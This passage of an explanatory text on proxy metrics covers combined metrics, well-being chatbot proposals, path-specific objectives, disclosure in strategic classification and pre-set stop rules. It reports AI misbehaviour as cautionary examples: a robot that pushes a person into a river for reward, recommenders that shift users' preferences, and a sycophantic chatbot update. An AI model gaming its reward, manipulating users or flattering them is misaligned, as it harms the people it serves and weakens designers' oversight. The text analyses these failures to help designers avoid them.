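A designer who distrusts one metric can combine several. But if an app adds activity and recorded sleep, the total is still a proxy, because a gain in one can offset a loss in the other and the total leaves out everything else. In this example, health equals activity plus sleep minus twice the strain on a user's joints, which the app can't measure.

| Plan | Activity | Sleep | App's total | Joint strain | Health |
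|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk walks | 6 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 11 |
| Late-night workouts | 13 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 10 |
| Hard morning runs | 8 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 7 |

The app chooses late-night workouts. If the designers require a sleep score of at least 6, it chooses the morning runs, which are worse for the user. No positive weights on sleep and activity would make it choose the walks, because the runs score the same on sleep and higher on activity. The designers need information about joints, not a better formula for combining the two measures.

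In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content feed, optimising any two of the four attributes also eventually made things worse. Extra metrics are still useful when they cover a serious omission, or when honest effort raises all of them and cheating raises only one. Limits can also prevent known harms, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out that using limits shifts the difficulty from writing a reward to choosing the right limits.

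### Asking people later

Designers can also ask people what they think after giving them time to reflect. Ranking Twitter posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger, but attacks on the opposing side remained about as common. Users' considered judgements can therefore improve a feed without fixing its effects on other people.

Partnership on AI describes a standard survey question about how satisfied people are with their lives as a whole these days, and notes that passing moods don't affect the answers much. It also recommends involving the people affected when choosing a metric and reviewing the choice as conditions change. YouTube added measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" to its ranking, but it hasn't explained exactly what they are, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

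Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) propose that chatbot companies offer an optional mode aimed at long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and they could overrule it. The company would ask volunteers days or weeks later about regret or progress towards their goals, and repeat its tests after major updates.

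One proposal includes three kinds of training signal. The first takes the fewest resources and scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's view. The second takes more resources and uses a model trained to predict later results from part of a conversation. The third takes the most and compares whole conversations by their later results. The first two are proxies for the third, so researchers would have to check them against those results.

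Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up answers may be sparse and biased, that collecting them raises privacy concerns, and that an optional mode can still steer people through its defaults and labels. They argue for the idea but don't test it. A chatbot trained to reduce reported regret could learn to reassure people about bad decisions. Where possible, the company should also check facts that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether someone who wanted to save money has done so.

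### Removing the gain from influencing people

Path-specific objectives, described earlier, remove a system's reward for influencing a chosen part of the user's state. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the robot could push them into a river.

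A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person off the path and takes the short route. With a path-specific objective, the robot calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the robot will take the short route. Similarly, a coaching app with a path-specific objective could still take advantage of users who were already anxious.

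The method requires designers to estimate what would have happened without the system's influence. They can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how the user's state normally changes, or assume it stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy.

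None of the design changes completely stopped the simulated users' preferences from shifting. The users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Rotating recommenders among groups of users, the remedy that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed, slowed the shift at first but led to a larger one in the end.

These results come from simulated users whose preferences the researchers could read directly. A real designer would need a way to observe users' beliefs or anxiety. Someone also has to decide which parts of a person's life the system shouldn't be rewarded for changing, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision.

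### Secrecy, disclosure and random rules

Hiding a rule can protect it for a while, as it did in the short Kenyan experiment, but people may eventually learn what it rewards. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier research in which people learn about a rule from others like themselves, so groups with less information can get unfair results.

Secrecy can also make a rule less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues define the "price of opacity" in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) as the extra error from hiding a strategy-robust rule instead of publishing it, and prove that it is positive under certain conditions. Suppose a lender sets its cut-off at 68 because it expects qualified applicants to raise their scores by up to 10 points. If the cut-off is secret, a qualified applicant who starts at 60 may guess that 65 is enough, stop there and be refused the loan.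 In Kenya, the robust rule made smaller errors when it was hidden, so the price of opacity was negative.

A rule that keeps changing creates a different problem. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as university applicants might do with earlier years' cut-offs. In the worst cases, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by either of two factors:

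- **1/(1 − γ)**, where γ is a number below one that measures how slowly people forget old rules. At γ = 0.9, this factor is 10.
- **k**, the largest number of different original profiles that people could change into the same profile.

Disclosing the lender's decision rule helps because applicants who can see that no possible change will get them accepted have no reason to change their features. The lender then sees their real features and can learn from them. Applicants who have to guess the rule may change their features anyway, and the lender can't tell what the original features were.

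This result depends on the assumptions that some rule would make no mistakes once people responded to it, and that the lender doesn't choose rules at random. A lender that already knew the perfect rule could use it without mistakes, even in secret. The result therefore shows that hiding a rule is risky while the lender is still learning, but it doesn't show that every published rule is more accurate.

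A lender could also choose its rule at random for each applicant. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, explain that the lender does better to announce the chosen rule before the applicant responds. Its extra mistakes compared with the best fixed rule can then grow more slowly than the number of applicants, whereas they may grow in proportion to that number if the lender keeps its choice secret.

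One method for lenders is to sometimes accept every applicant. Applicants then don't need to change their features, so the lender sees their real ones and later learns who repays. But the lender also knowingly makes some bad loans.

When a perfect rule exists, Hutton and colleagues prove that randomising improves the worst-case guarantee only over runs of up to roughly d × Δ² applicants, where d measures the complexity of the set of possible rules and Δ is the largest number of changes available from any one profile. With d = 5 and Δ = 20, that is about 2,000 applicants, ignoring constant factors. Their results assume that the lender knows every change each applicant could make. All of these disclosure results concern accuracy, and an institution may still owe people an explanation even when secrecy would make its decisions more accurate.

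### Preparing to stop

Designers need a way to notice when a remedy has failed. They can measure the goal in a way the system never trains on, such as by having nurses check the blood pressure and fitness of a random sample of users. Designers must also avoid using that measure to choose among many versions. If they test 50 versions and keep the best one, they again select partly for luck.

A company can decide before launching an app what result would make it stop. Suppose 2% of users normally get injured each month, and the company follows 1,000 randomly chosen users. It will halt the launch if more than 30 of them are injured in a month. If the app does no harm, this rule causes a false alarm in about 1% of months. If the app doubles the injury rate, the company has about a 94% chance of catching the problem in the first month. With only 100 users, it would expect two injuries a month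 normally and four if the rate doubled, a difference that could easily be chance.

Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for staff to explain away a bad result when other numbers look good, as user ratings did before the GPT-4o update. But a limit would have helped with that update only if OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy. Restoring an old version also can't undo what has already happened to users. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that designers must make sure the system doesn't hinder them from changing its objective.

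Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, such as a prompt that arrives during a funeral. They are useful only if they reach someone with the authority to change the system. But people complain only about harms they notice. Patients passed over by a cost-based score may never have known the score existed, and people who talked to a flattering chatbot often called it fair. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if staff earn bonuses for keeping it low.

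Designers can also choose not to give the system an automated target. A coaching app could let users choose a few reminders and send them at fixed times. This has drawbacks, since *Building less-flawed metrics* credits metrics with improvements in business, medicine and education, and human judgement can be biased in ways that are hard to check. Sometimes little is lost, as in Google's PEARL trial, where by the second month messages chosen by reinforcement learning had no clear advantage over those chosen by fixed rules.
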